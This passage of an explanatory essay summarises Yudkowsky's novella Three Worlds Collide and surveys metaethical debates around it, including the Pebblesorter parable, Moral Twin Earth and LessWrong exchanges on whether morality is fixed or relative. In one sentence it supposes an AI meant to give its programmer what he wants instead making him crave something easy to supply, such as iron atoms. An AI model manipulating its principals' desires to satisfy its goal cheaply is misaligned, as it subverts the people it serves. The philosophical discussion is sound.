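# Three Worlds Collide: Yudkowsky's Novella of Alien Values, and the Arguments About Morality Built on It

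## What is Three Worlds Collide, and what happens in it?

*Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a science-fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. A human research ship meets two alien species within about a day of each other, and all three crews discover that they cannot bear to leave the others' way of life alone. One species, the Babyeaters, eats most of its own children, who are old enough to talk and who protest as they die. The other, the Superhappies, has rid itself of suffering and sees humans, who still suffer, much as the humans see the Babyeaters. The story has since become a stock example in arguments about whether morality is objective, how easily the future could lose what people value, and what a fair bargain between hostile moralities would look like.

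Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Collide* in eight parts, one a day from 30 January 2009, on Overcoming Bias, a blog about self-deception and errors of judgment. LessWrong, the community site he founded soon afterwards, now hosts the story. When one reader doubted that fiction belonged on the blog, Yudkowsky replied that people were asking him at the time what sort of values aliens might have.

Yudkowsky said he wrote the story to illustrate "some points on naturalistic metaethics" along with other questions of rational conduct. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Whether the humans should rescue the Babyeaters' children is an ethical question, while whether a Babyeater who calls the eating "good" means what a human would mean is a metaethical one. Naturalistic metaethics tries to answer such questions without appealing to anything outside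 the natural world. In the story, the ship's commander studied metaethics in school at sixteen, so that he would never think God or some bedrock moral fact had the right to overrule his own scruples.

Yudkowsky says the story was both widely popular and widely criticized. Above it he printed praise from Peter Watts, a Hugo-nominated science-fiction novelist, who wrote *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while the story was still being published in parts. Watts compared it to something Jonathan Swift might have written if he had trained in game theory. He especially admired the aliens' biology, and he warned readers that so far the action consisted of people sitting around a table tearing their hair out.

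Those readers disagreed. One thought the moral problem lost most of its force once the Superhappies turned up, since a stronger party would now deal with the Babyeaters whatever the humans chose. Another found the translation implausible, because the ship's market analyst cannot make sense of the ship's own markets, yet the crew trusts its reading of an entire alien archive after a day. A third replied that the story is a thought experiment and that its unlikely devices exist to serve it. That seems right, but it leaves open whether we can learn anything about real minds from a thought experiment with so many unlikely parts, and several of the later disputes depend on the answer.

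### A future without AI

*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* opens with a warning that the story describes "an impossible outcome". In its future, AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked, biotechnology worked only partly, and humanity somehow survived and learned to travel faster than light. Yudkowsky really did think this was impossible. He had spent years arguing that machines more intelligent than people would, for better or worse, make the largest decisions in place of humans, so he had to remove those machines to write about people making such a decision. Nobody aboard the ship can ask a superior intelligence what to do, and none settled the matter centuries earlier, so a few officers at a conference table have to choose for their species. The ship does have useful software, including an old statistical translation program that the plot depends on.

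Medicine has advanced enough that people live for centuries, and professionals earn the title of Lord or Lady after a hundred years in one line of work. Crews use betting and trading markets to help run their ships, because the prices pool their judgments. In this crisis the markets fail. Traders are scrambling to cover losses that would destroy nearly all their capital at home, and prices swing too wildly to be useful, so the decision falls to the commander.

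Lord Akon, the Conference Chair, is an Administrator by profession. An Administrator hears all the advice and then decides alone. His accumulated pay is held in escrow in case he makes an indefensible mistake, and Akon has a hundred and twenty years of it at stake. The Ship's Confessor guards the crew's sanity and wears a silver hood that hides his face and alters his voice. He alone may carry a stunner, for use on an officer whose mind has broken down, and his order has sworn never to command. The Lord Pilot, who is quick to anger and willing to die for a cause, opposes Akon the most. The conference also includes the Lady Sensory, who runs the detectors; a Lord Programmer; an Engineer; a psychologist promoted on the spot to Xenopsychologist; and a Master of Fandom, whose field is fiction.

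### The Babyeaters

Ships travel through wormholes between stars, called starlines. When a starline near the human colony of Huygens flares up, the research ship *Impossible Possible World* goes through it to see why. At the far end it finds a nova, caused by a white dwarf drawing hydrogen off its companion star until the dwarf's surface ignited. Two other species arrive at the same time, which several readers found suspicious. Yudkowsky explained to them that the nova had made every starline leading to that star flare, which drew in any neighbouring species.

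A second ship, an icosahedron of mirrors, is already there. Its crew has left the shields down and sends the humans an enormous quantity of data, followed by a short message. The translation program, with a stated confidence of 70 per cent, renders part of the message as "You have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies." The humans laugh, then send back a careful reply followed by a selection of their own texts.

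A day later the crew is no longer laughing. The aliens are crystalline creatures who may each produce a hundred children, of whom perhaps one survives. The adults eat the others at an age closer to a human preteen's than a baby's. The children have full-sized brains, and they run, argue and scream. The Engineer later adds that the brain, a nugget of hard crystal, survives in the parent's stomach for about a month before it degrades. The parents love their children and consider eating them noble because it overcomes that love. The aliens have reached the stars and could alter themselves to bear one child at a time, but they have declined to. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and their word for "wrong" shares a symbol with "mercy".

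The quarrel that follows takes up most of the second part. The Lady Sensory asks what will happen to the children, and the Master of Fandom starts to say that one cannot impose human standards on another species. She slaps him. He was starting to express relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only by the standards of some group, so that eating children could be right for Babyeaters and wrong for humans. After the Confessor stops her from slapping him again, she asks whether it would be right for the Babyeaters to eat human children if they wanted to. The Lord Pilot says no, and he agrees with her that it makes no difference whose children they are.

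He wants to destroy the alien ship while the humans still have surprise on their side, go home, raise an army and invade. The Master of Fandom then asks what will happen when the rescued children grow up, since they will want to eat children of their own. The Pilot suggests altering their genes so that each bears only one child. The Xenopsychologist says they would grow up loathing themselves, and that killing them would be kinder. The options are to exterminate the species, rule it forever while it lives in misery, or let the eating go on, and nobody can bring himself to choose.

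Akon refuses to fire in any case, because the Babyeaters have held their fire even though they can now work out that humans do not eat their children and know that their own ship is weaker. He sees the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the Pilot threatens to have the conference remove Akon, the Confessor orders everyone to stop. The Confessor guards sanity, not morality, so he has no objection to a crusade as such, but the Pilot has declared one without saying what he would put in place of what he destroys. The Confessor says the crew has known of the problem for less than a day and should keep discussing it before anyone proposes solutions.

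The Babyeaters then write again to persuade the humans to eat their own children. They have clearly worked hard on the message, which is two megabytes of something close to verse, and they try to argue from principles that would hold on any planet. This is an appeal to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If the duty to winnow one's children were such a truth, humans would be mistaken to ignore it, just as they would be mistaken if they got a sum wrong. Using evolution as their example, they argue that a species that bears hundreds of young and eats most of them undergoes stronger selection, evolves faster and so survives longer, and that survival ought to matter to everyone.

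The crew refutes the argument in a minute or two. They point out that human reproduction already selects among millions of sperm, and that the Babyeaters could bear thousands of young instead of hundreds but have never tried it. The Xenopsychologist adds that the Babyeaters were eating their children for millions of years before they had heard of evolution. Akon admits that he had thought of writing a similar message to the Babyeaters, and he no longer expects it to work any better. While they talk, a third ship arrives.

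### The Superhappies

The ship is a hideous mass of tentacles and pustules, and it has no shield but is unaffected by the radiation around it. The newcomers already know English because the Babyeaters forwarded everything the humans had sent them. Their greeting declares love, asks whether the humans would like to have sex, and includes a badly inaccurate pornographic film that their software generated in seconds. Their genes and thoughts travel in the same chemical medium, so sex and conversation are the same act for them, and partners share each other's minds directly. When their first spokesman learns that human brains and human DNA are separate systems, he weeps and concludes that there is no trace of love anywhere among the stars.

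Soon afterwards he screams and the picture vanishes. His crew has grasped what the Babyeaters do and can no longer function. Three sisters take over the ship, and one of them, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, speaks for the species from then on. The translator shows her as a pale, composed woman in grey. A kiritsugu inherits the discipline of early members of her species who gave up happiness to become better at helping others, and the office exists for emergencies like this one. The Confessor recognises something like a colleague in her, though she commands and he has sworn not to.

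She argues to Akon from values that humans already profess. Humans prefer pleasure to pain, truth to lies and peace to violence, and so do her people. When her people acquired the technology, they acted on these preferences by removing bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict from their lives, and they have no crime or war. Humans still suffer all of these, and because Superhappies feel what others feel, human suffering hurts them. She asks whether humanity will remedy this.

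Akon tries two replies to the Lady 3rd. The first is that she, too, must sometimes prefer pain to pleasure, since she would presumably think less of herself if she did not hurt when others hurt. She tells him he has misread the evidence. Her species has a general capacity to share feelings and never bothered to cut pain out of it, because it did not expect to meet star travellers who had not repaired themselves. If it ever meets a people it cannot repair, it will stop sharing their pain but keep an urge to relieve it. His second reply is that humans have chosen to live as they do. She answers that this matters less to her people's values than to his, and that human children have chosen nothing. A child in pain calls for it to stop without reflecting on its meaning, she says, and her people will answer, with sixty-five thousand ships if need be. As she speaks, Akon remembers the Xenopsychologist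 saying that the Babyeaters' children, who run from their parents and do not yet share the adults' outlook, are a lot like human children.

Between the demand and the offer, an exhausted Akon asks the Confessor whether humanity took a wrong turning. The Confessor tells him that the aliens' existence is no evidence of it, because they are not asking the question that humans ask. He also draws back his hood. He is more than five hundred years old, born on Earth before anyone could cure ageing, and in his youth he was a violent thief who sold drugs. His generation once came close to overthrowing the government over a change in the law that also shocked Yudkowsky's readers, and he takes this as proof that the old must advise and never rule. The two men disagree about one factual question, whether humanity would have rescued the children whatever it took. Akon is sure it would have, while the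 Confessor thinks people would have wept, weighed the sacrifices and got used to the situation.

### The offer and the answer

When the conference meets again, the officers have worked out that war is hopeless. The Lord Programmer estimates from the delays in conversation that Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans. Their ship is feeding on the nova's debris and growing by 2 per cent an hour, fast enough to divide in two every thirty-five hours. Akon therefore asks the Lady 3rd what she intends to do, and she proposes to combine the three species' utility functions.

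A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes an agent prefers, which lets us compare its preferences with someone else's. For example, a Babyeater and a human might score three possible futures for the Babyeaters. In the first, parents go on eating children who are aware of it. In the second, they eat children who are not yet conscious, and in the third, they eat no children. The Babyeater might score these futures 10, 6 and 0, and the human might score them 0, 7 and 10. These numbers are invented, since the story gives none. The combined scores are 10, 13 and 10, so the second future has the highest total even though neither the Babyeater nor the human ranks it first.

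The Lady 3rd's plan works the same way. Each species would change its desires to be more like the others'. The Babyeaters would eat only children who had never become conscious, humans would stop feeling pain and start eating such children too, and the Superhappies would acquire a taste for art and jokes. She says the Babyeaters will probably refuse, and that if they do, her people will impose the change on them. The Lord Pilot immediately rejects the plan. The Xenopsychologist says she does not think refusing is an option.

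The Engineer then reports that one constant in the Babyeaters' physics differs from humanity's value by a factor of ten billion. He tested it on the ship's drive and found that the Babyeaters are right. Human physicists must have hidden the true value long ago, because it means that any ship with a medium-sized drive can blow up a star. A star's starlines vanish with it, so the crew could destroy this system and themselves to leave the Superhappies no route to human space.

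The people around the table are relieved, and some even smile grimly, until Akon points out that with the star gone, nobody could reach the Babyeaters either, and they would go on eating their children indefinitely. Humanity could stay as it is only by abandoning those children. Akon admits that if they save the children instead, the Superhappies will turn people into something less than human, though not very much less, and he says there will still be stories and love.

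The Lady 3rd asks Akon for his answer, and he tells her that he cannot speak for all humankind. She replies that he is not an unusual human decision-maker, so his choice is good evidence of what the others would choose. He reflects that her side has cooperated as fairly as it knew how, and that humanity can only do the same. He says that he himself is inclined to accept. The story then has two endings.

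## Do the humans and the aliens disagree about right and wrong, or mean different things by the words?

When Akon asks the Confessor whether humanity took a wrong turning, he is treating the objections of two starfaring species as possible evidence that humans live wrongly. The Confessor replies that the aliens' objections aren't about right and wrong. Babyeaters try to do the baby-eating thing and Superhappies the super-happy thing, he says, and neither has any bearing on the right thing. "They are not asking the same question we are", he says, whatever alien word the translator has matched to the human "should".

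Akon learned all this at school, but it does not comfort him. He has been thinking about a ten-year-old screaming with a broken finger, and about the fact that humans only partly numb the area. The Confessor attributes the doubt to Akon's brain, which raises an alarm whenever something human-shaped disagrees with it, as the Lady 3rd does when she appears on his screen as a woman. The Confessor then asks whether Akon would like a life without pain or sorrow. Akon says not really, and the Confessor shrugs and tells him that he has made his judgment and that there is nothing else to consult.

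If the Confessor is correct, the Babyeaters could learn every fact the humans know and still eat their children, because they are not making a mistake that anyone could show them. The alternative is that humans and Babyeaters hold opinions about the same subject, right and wrong, and the Babyeaters' opinion is false, as an opinion about the age of the Earth can be false. Somebody could then, in principle, show them their mistake.

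### The pebble-sorters and the fixed question

Yudkowsky worked out the theory behind this speech on Overcoming Bias in the summer of 2008, about six months before he published the story. It is easiest to understand through *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008), his parable about a species that cares more than anything about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Nobody in the species can say what makes a heap correct. In early times they built heaps of 23 or 29. Then a Great Leader named Biko proclaimed a heap of 91, and his followers copied it. Centuries later, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong and scattered all such heaps, including Biko's original. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. It ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and the side that favored heaps of 1957 reluctantly gave way.

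The Pebblesorters cannot put it into words, but they want heaps whose sizes are prime numbers. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is not the product of two smaller whole numbers, and 91 is 7 times 13, while 1957 is 19 times 103. So their disputes had true answers all along. The local cynics, whom Yudkowsky calls Heap Relativists, hold that opinion about heaps merely drifts and that nothing makes 91 really incorrect. They are wrong, because 91 was no more prime under Biko than it was afterwards. A human can know this and feel no urge to scatter any heap, but most Pebblesorters cannot imagine that. They are about to build artificial intelligences, and they expect any sufficiently clever machine to see that a heap of 8 is incorrect and so refuse to build one. The machine would certainly work out that 8 is not prime, but whether it minded would depend on how they had built it.

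In *The Meaning of Right* (2008) Yudkowsky argues that humans relate to rightness much as the Pebblesorters relate to correctness. Suppose a child is on a railway track, and pressing a button pulls a string that flips a switch that stops the train and saves her. Pressing the button is right because of what it leads to, and so is each step after it. If we ask why the child should live, someone may answer that she might grow up to be a scientist. We can ask why that matters too, but eventually the reasons stop at something people care about for no further reason. Yudkowsky thinks that if we could replace the word "right" with what it stands for, we would get an enormous question that starts with whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives and whether there was justice. It would also include the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. People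 ask this question all the time, but nobody can write it out, just as nobody can list their own neurons.

He then distinguishes two ways to define a word like "sexy." It could be a rule with two inputs, the person looking and the person looked at, so that the answer changes with the onlooker. Or it could name one fixed taste and depend only on the person looked at. Yudkowsky uses "right" in the fixed way. Suppose someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. If "right" depended on his current desires, killing would now be right. In his sense, it depends only on the situation, and people would still die, so killing is still wrong. If he killed someone after taking the pill, he would be acting on something other than morality.

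Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, summarized Yudkowsky's theory as "I should do X" meaning that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, and in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) he explained the theory again by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator works out the sum of 2 and 3. The other calculator works out what it is about to display, so it can never be wrong, because whatever it displays is the correct answer. If "right" meant whatever I would choose, people would be like the second calculator, and any choice they made would be right.

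Yudkowsky came to this view by thinking about AI. A machine with the goal of giving its programmer whatever he wants could do best by making him strongly want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms, and then supplying plenty of them. People do not regard that as a good future, which suggests that they care about their friends and their freedom directly, and not only about having their desires satisfied.

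But Ord's formula is easy to repair. We can tie it to the person I am now, before any pill, and ask what that person would attempt with full information. This comes close to Yudkowsky's view, because his enormous question already includes the arguments that would sway me. The two views still differ in the order of explanation. For Yudkowsky, my better-informed self is a good guide to what is right, as a careful accountant is to a sum, but her verdict is not what makes it right.

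### Why the Babyeaters can stay unmoved

A Babyeater could understand humans' moral question as well as any human does and still might not care about the answer. Yudkowsky explains why in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He treats a mind as a physical system. Suppose a mind registers agreement with some argument by raising a transistor to +3 volts at a certain moment. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets it to −3. The second mind would not register agreement however good the argument was, so whether an argument compels anyone depends on the mind that hears it. Yudkowsky adds that a trillion bits are enough to specify two to the power of a trillion different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. Nor can we find a neutral judge by stripping a mind of all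 its assumptions, since he says that would leave only a rock.

This proves less than some people have thought, because the little grey man can refuse arithmetic as easily as ethics. A later LessWrong post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, makes this point in response to news that someone had used the 2008 argument as a decisive refutation of moral realism. Its author had always understood Yudkowsky's argument to cover mathematics and science too. But 2 plus 3 equals 5 even if some mind refuses to accept it, so a Babyeater unmoved by a moral argument might simply be wrong, like someone who refuses to accept that 91 is divisible by 7.

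The story illustrates a difference between disagreements about physics and disagreements about morality. When the Babyeaters' figure for a physical constant differed from the humans' figure, the Engineer tested it on the ship's drive and found that the humans had it wrong. Mistakes about physics eventually harm a species, since its ships explode or never leave the ground, and a mind that reasons badly about poison does not last long. The Babyeaters have eaten their children for millions of years and have reached the stars anyway. No experiment on either ship would come out differently depending on whether eating children is wrong. Yudkowsky would say that the only thing left to find out is the answer to the human question, and the Babyeaters could find that out tomorrow and still eat their children.

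### The Babyeaters' treatise

The Babyeaters do not share the Confessor's theory. Ever since adopting the scientific method, they have held that a large group that goes wrong has probably made an honest mistake from too little information. A whole species that lets its children live could look to them like such a group, and they send it a treatise with the arguments it seems to be missing. The Babyeaters are moral realists, and their treatise is in effect a test of that view.

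The Babyeaters' main argument is that harsher selection speeds up evolution and so helps a species survive longer, which they take to matter everywhere. The crew's remark about sperm counters the claim that humans select less harshly, a mistake the Babyeaters seem to make because they have no sperm or eggs of their own. The more serious problem is the word "universal". Evolution is universal in the sense that it happens everywhere, as gravity does, but it does not follow that everybody ought to want more of it. Yudkowsky had already discussed a similar rule in *The Meaning of Right*, where he wrote that even people who claim to know nothing about morality can tell that it does not consist of doing whatever best spreads one's genes. Survival is a better premise, because humans do care about it, but it is only one part of a long question that also includes what happens to the children.

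The Lord Pilot asks whether the Babyeaters have tried bearing thousands of young to speed up evolution further. His question suggests that their argument isn't what motivates them, though it doesn't show that the argument is unsound, since a hypocrite can give good reasons. The Lady Sensory nevertheless proposes that humans talk the Babyeaters into some equivalent of selecting among sperm, which would give them their evolution without the deaths. The Xenopsychologist, losing patience, tells her that the Babyeaters aren't eating their young for the sake of evolution. Each species has looked for a way to change the other by appealing to its stated reasons, but those reasons don't drive either species' behavior.

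The treatise also appeals to human authorities. The Babyeaters argue that eating one's children proves loyalty to the tribe and a willingness to sacrifice, and they quote famous humans praising both. They also cite old environmentalist writing about population control, as well as Adolf Hitler, whom they take for a respected lawgiver because humans once put him in charge of a country. If Yudkowsky's theory is right, this method is more promising than the appeal to evolution, since it starts from things humans value. It fails because it picks loyalty from many human values and lets it alone decide the question, while humans who admire loyalty also care what people are loyal to.

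The Confessor insists that someone read the whole document, because the aliens wrote it honestly and in good will. He has another reason if he believes his own theory that "right" covers the arguments that would persuade humans on reflection, since nobody can know in advance that two megabytes of alien verse contain no such arguments. The crew finds none, and the Xenopsychologist does not expect humans to do any better at persuading the aliens. She doubts that anyone could twist a Babyeater's thinking enough to make it believe that eating babies was not a babyeating thing to do.

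### Relativism, realism and Jackson

On Yudkowsky's theory, eating children is wrong even when Babyeaters do it, and it would still be wrong if every human came to like it. The theory is easy to mistake for relativism, the position that the Master of Fandom was starting to express when the Lady Sensory slapped him, but it does not hold that anything is "right for" anybody. The Lady Sensory can truthfully say that eating children is wrong without first persuading any Babyeaters, but not that they are mistaken about rightness, because they have no beliefs about it until they study humans.

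Yudkowsky is a moral realist if moral realism means only that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Philosophers often mean something stronger, which David Enoch calls robust realism. On this view, moral truths do not depend on any creature's responses, and they give everybody reasons to act. One question listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* is how moral facts, if there are any, set a standard for our behaviour. A robust realist thinks they set one for Babyeaters too, while Yudkowsky thinks they guide only minds that already care about morality. He imagines a great light in the sky announcing that happiness is bad and that people should kill some babies, and he points out that obeying it would still be our own decision.

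The robust realist can reasonably reply that the light is wrong, but the Babyeaters are harder to answer. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who discussed Yudkowsky's theory on LessWrong, was willing to call such creatures unreasonable, arguing that there is no reason to want babies eaten for its own sake. He accepts that reason must then mean more than skill at getting what one wants, since the Babyeaters have that skill. It is hard to say what more it means without just describing human concerns again, and a Babyeater philosopher could build a rival notion of reason the same way.

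Frank Jackson's moral functionalism is the view in academic philosophy closest to Yudkowsky's. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit hold that moral words get their meaning from their role in folk morality, the moral opinions that ordinary people share. An act is right if it has whatever property plays the "is morally right" role there. They modelled this on an account of words for mental states, on which "pain" gets its meaning from everyday psychology, as roughly the thing that injuries cause and that makes people wince. Like Yudkowsky, they take "right" as shorthand for a large, complicated set of ordinary judgments, and they need no special moral substance to make those judgments true. One LessWrong reader grouped Yudkowsky's view with those of Jackson, Peter Railton and Richard Brandt.

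Jackson looks for the tangle in a shared theory that competent speakers could in principle state and improve by argument, while Yudkowsky thinks it sits mostly unspoken in human brains. The Babyeaters illustrate the difference because they also have a folk morality, with a word they use to praise, blame and decide. The translator was right to match that word with "good" if we count only how it functions, but the two words differ in meaning if we also count what Babyeaters apply theirs to, as Jackson does. Jackson allowed that communities whose moralities never converged might each mean something different by "right", which sounds more relativist than anything Yudkowsky accepts.

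### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published the best-known argument against theories of this kind in 1991 and kept developing it for years. They based it on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. The inhabitants call it "water". Putnam judged, and many philosophers agree, that their word means something different from ours, so if a visitor from Earth says that water is H2O and a local denies it, they are not contradicting each other.

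Some moral realists, including Richard Boyd, had proposed that "good", like "water", refers to whatever natural property has guided people's use of the word. Horgan and Timmons tested the idea with a variation on Twin Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" just as we do, to judge actions, to settle what to do and to hold each other to account. But suppose our use of the words turns out to follow consequences, while theirs follows duties that hold whatever the consequences. Horgan and Timmons suggest this could be because the twins feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. When the two peoples meet, an Earthling says it is right to break a promise to save five lives, and a twin says it is wrong.

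If "right" worked like "water", the two should realise that they are using different words that sound the same, and stop arguing. That seems absurd, because they appear to disagree about what is right. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the meaning of "right" cannot depend on which property guides its use. In 2009 they used the same case to argue against Jackson.

Yudkowsky does not rest his theory on what causes people to use a word, but it does have the feature that Horgan and Timmons attack, since on his theory a people with a different enough standard means something different by its moral words. *Three Worlds Collide* is close to a Moral Twin Earth with the differences enlarged, and its characters do not behave as the Confessor's theory would lead us to expect. When the Lady Sensory hears what the Babyeater word for "good" means, her first thought is to ask whether someone could convince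 them that they are wrong. The Babyeaters compose something as long as several novels to convince the humans, which is more effort than people usually put into a dispute over vocabulary.

The story translates the Babyeater word for "good" as "to eat children". If that is literally what the word means, "eating children is good" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and nobody should need evolution, survival or loyalty to support it. Yet the Babyeaters' treatise appeals to all three. They act as if they think eating children is good for some further reason, which humans might come to see. A critic can fairly say that Yudkowsky wrote a scene of moral disagreement and then had a wise character deny that it was one.

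Yudkowsky has a partial answer, which he first gave to a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. Moore noticed that whatever definition of "good" a philosopher offers, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. Yudkowsky replies that the question people ask when they call something good is enormous, and they can't recognise it when someone describes it, so even a correct definition feels open to doubt. The same would hold for Babyeaters. Their word for "good" would have "to eat children" as its root, but the standard behind it would also include the honour, friendship and good of the tribe that grew up around the eating. They could then argue with one another and be wrong, just as the Pebblesorters were wrong about 91. Their arguments would be misdirected only if they addressed them to humans, who judge by a different standard.

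The Pebblesorters offer the best reason to distrust the strong impression that the humans and the Babyeaters disagree. The Pebblesorters' word "correct" does everything that "right" does on Moral Twin Earth. It governs why they eat, why they mate and when they go to war. But if a Pebblesorter calls a heap of 91 incorrect, and a human agrees that 91 is not prime but does not care, it would be odd to say that the two disagree about what is right. If the Pebblesorters began grinding up human cities for pebbles, we would immediately want to tell them that they were wrong to do it. Their word would mean the same thing as before, but they would now want something that humans want to prevent. This suggests that our sense of disagreement depends on conflicts over what will happen. The Babyeaters present such a conflict from the start, because humans want the children to live and the adults want to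 eat them.

In 1952 R. M. Hare described a missionary among cannibals who use their word for "good" to commend people who have collected many scalps. Hare thought that the missionary and the cannibals do disagree, because the word is for commending and they commend opposite things. Horgan and Timmons likewise think that moral words serve mainly to take a stand on what to do. On this account the Confessor is wrong, because humans and Babyeaters ask the same question, "What shall we do?", and give opposite answers.

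Yudkowsky could reply that nobody can answer "What shall we do?" without some standard for choosing, and that a mind with the question but no standard is no different from the rock. This does not fully answer Hare, who did not think that people choose without standards. He thought the standards could vary while the word kept the same meaning. Both sides can accept everything that happens in the story, including a Babyeater who knows all the facts and goes on eating babies. They disagree about whether a word's function counts as its meaning.

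The choice matters more for disagreements between humans. Horgan and Timmons's twins differ from us only in being more prone to guilt and less to sympathy, and some humans differ from one another in the same way. If such differences change the meaning of "right", many people who argue about morality are talking about different things. Chappell pressed this point with the example of two people who disagree about abortion and would not change their minds given more information. Yudkowsky replies that human minds are much alike, so most moral disagreements between people may be between rough approximations to the same answer, which more facts and thought could bring together. For example, three people who find a pie will all think of dividing it in three. He grants that a psychopath may insist on the whole pie, and that politics and game theory may then be the only ways to deal with him.

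### Are the Babyeaters biased?

A reader commenting as DB Ellis under *In Praise of Baby-Eating* argued that the Babyeaters were incapable of objectivity about their morality and prone to extreme rationalisation, and that their views were wrong. Ellis holds an ideal-observer theory, on which the better moral judgment is the one a fully informed and unbiased observer would make. He thought the Superhappies also lacked objectivity, because they judged human suffering by their own revulsion at it instead of by what it was like for the humans.

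Peter Watts, whose blog it was, distrusted Ellis's use of the word "mild" for human suffering, because two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall for a starving man in Malawi and a hardship for Bill Gates. Watts thought one could call the Babyeaters simply wrong only by taking human expectations as the universal norm, and that groups that had treated their own expectations this way had seldom ended well. Ellis answered that he meant the opposite, that suffering should be judged by how it feels to the one who suffers. A good judge, he said, tries to understand every party's experience from the inside, including that of the 99 per cent of Babyeaters who die in the winnowing. He admitted that humans might be just as self-deceived as the Babyeaters. As a remedy, he proposed having the Superhappies make the adults feel the children's agony directly.

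Watts's rice example does little damage to Ellis's argument. It shows that suffering depends on what a person is used to, which Ellis can include among the facts. The trouble is that the Babyeater adults already love their children and know that they suffer, and they call the eating noble because it overcomes that love. Feeling the child's pain more strongly might only make the sacrifice seem greater to them. Ellis's ideal observer also depends on values, since it gives weight to every creature's experience and counts pain against an action. These are excellent values, and most humans share them to some degree, but a Babyeater could describe its own ideal observer, perfectly informed and free of mercy, which the Babyeater would consider a corrupting influence. Ellis conceded that his remedy might not be enough.

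Ellis has a stronger case when he suspects that the Babyeaters agree less than they seem to. They execute heretics and have always treated merciful parents as traitors, so we do not know what they would think if dissent were safe. The Xenopsychologist also finds them more prone to rationalisation than humans. None of this conflicts with Yudkowsky's theory, under which a species can be wrong about its own question for centuries. On reflection, some Babyeaters might discover that their question had a gentler answer than they supposed. But they might equally discover that it did not, and Ellis would then have no further argument to offer them.

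### Whose question is it?

Luke Muehlhauser, who soon afterwards ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, asked LessWrong's readers in January 2011 what Yudkowsky's theory was. Chappell replied that "right" means, roughly, promoting certain things such as life and happiness, and that it means this because the speaker values those things. Chappell thought this only hid the relativism at a deeper level. On this theory, a man who took the murder pill and said "murder is right" would be telling the truth in his own slightly altered language. Any speaker could know, just from how the word gets its meaning, that his own deepest values were right.

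Muehlhauser said this came close to his own worry. He suspected that giving "right" a fixed reference was a kind of trick, perhaps unintended, that let the word still sound absolute after Yudkowsky had removed what used to justify that. He also thought the matter needed to be settled urgently if anyone meant to build the theory into an AI.

The theory can answer part of the charge, because nobody knows his own enormous question well enough to be sure of his values. Biko was sure about 91 and slave owners were sure about slavery, but they were wrong. On this theory, though, nobody's most basic values can be mistaken, because there is no deeper standard for them to fail. Yudkowsky accepts this in *The Meaning of Right*, where he tells readers who hoped for a morality binding on every mind that he cannot give it back to them. Chappell thinks that anyone who believes this should accept error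 theory, the bleaker view that moral talk aims at something that does not exist. The choice between Yudkowsky's theory and error theory depends on how much of the ordinary meaning of "wrong" is a claim on every possible mind. Akon's teachers evidently hoped that a civilisation could drop that claim and still use the word.

Later in 2011 Muehlhauser proposed his own view, pluralistic moral reductionism. He argued that people mean different things by moral words, and that once a speaker tells us which meaning she has in mind, we can often settle whether she is right by looking at the facts. On this view, whether humans and Babyeaters disagree depends on what the Lady Sensory meant by "wrong" when she asked about convincing them. But speakers may be unable to say which meaning they have in mind. The Pebblesorters could not have said what they meant by "correct", and Yudkowsky thinks humans are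 in the same position. Muehlhauser knew that people often need help to work out what they mean, and he wanted part of metaethics to provide it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular LessWrong contributor, doubted that humans share a single moral question to work out. Yudkowsky had recently written that morality is logic. Dai replied at the end of 2012, in *Morality Isn't Logical*, that once a mathematician has checked a proof in a consistent system, she can stop worrying that someone will prove the opposite. But people often overturn one moral argument with another, and nobody has shown that a person who heard the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, would end up with the same beliefs. For all anyone knows, Dai wrote, the beliefs of someone thinking hard about fairness are taking a random walk. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) commented on the exchange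 in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, though he thought some ideas popular on the site were borderline pseudoscience.

Dai's objection challenges a central part of the theory, because Yudkowsky counts the arguments that would persuade us as part of what "right" means. If the order of the arguments changes our conclusions, they do not define one answer. Yudkowsky had already qualified his claim in 2008, asserting a single ideal morality only so far as the extrapolation is coherent. He replied to Dai that he does not derive his moral views from axioms but appeals to reasons that he hopes other people share, and that he claims only that someone could in principle describe those reasons exactly. Dai answered that this claim was either too weak, since one can describe any kind of thinking as an algorithm, or stronger than anyone could yet justify.

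Another participant gave the most hopeful reply, comparing moral thinkers to the followers of Pythagoras, who had no clear idea of what a number was and split into camps over whether some were irrational. Later mathematicians made the subject precise, and moral thinkers may still be at the Pythagorean stage. Dai did not rule this out, but said that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, and that learning how may be harder because human values, unlike numbers, may have no simple description.

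The crew of the *Impossible Possible World* read the treatise after a day of watching films of children being eaten. It is hard to believe that they would have started eating their own children if they had read it first. It is more plausible that reading it first would have changed who sided with the Lord Pilot and who with the Master of Fandom over invading. So when the Confessor speaks of the question "we" are asking, he may be claiming more agreement among humans about invading than he can know exists.

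## Could intelligent species evolve moralities this different?

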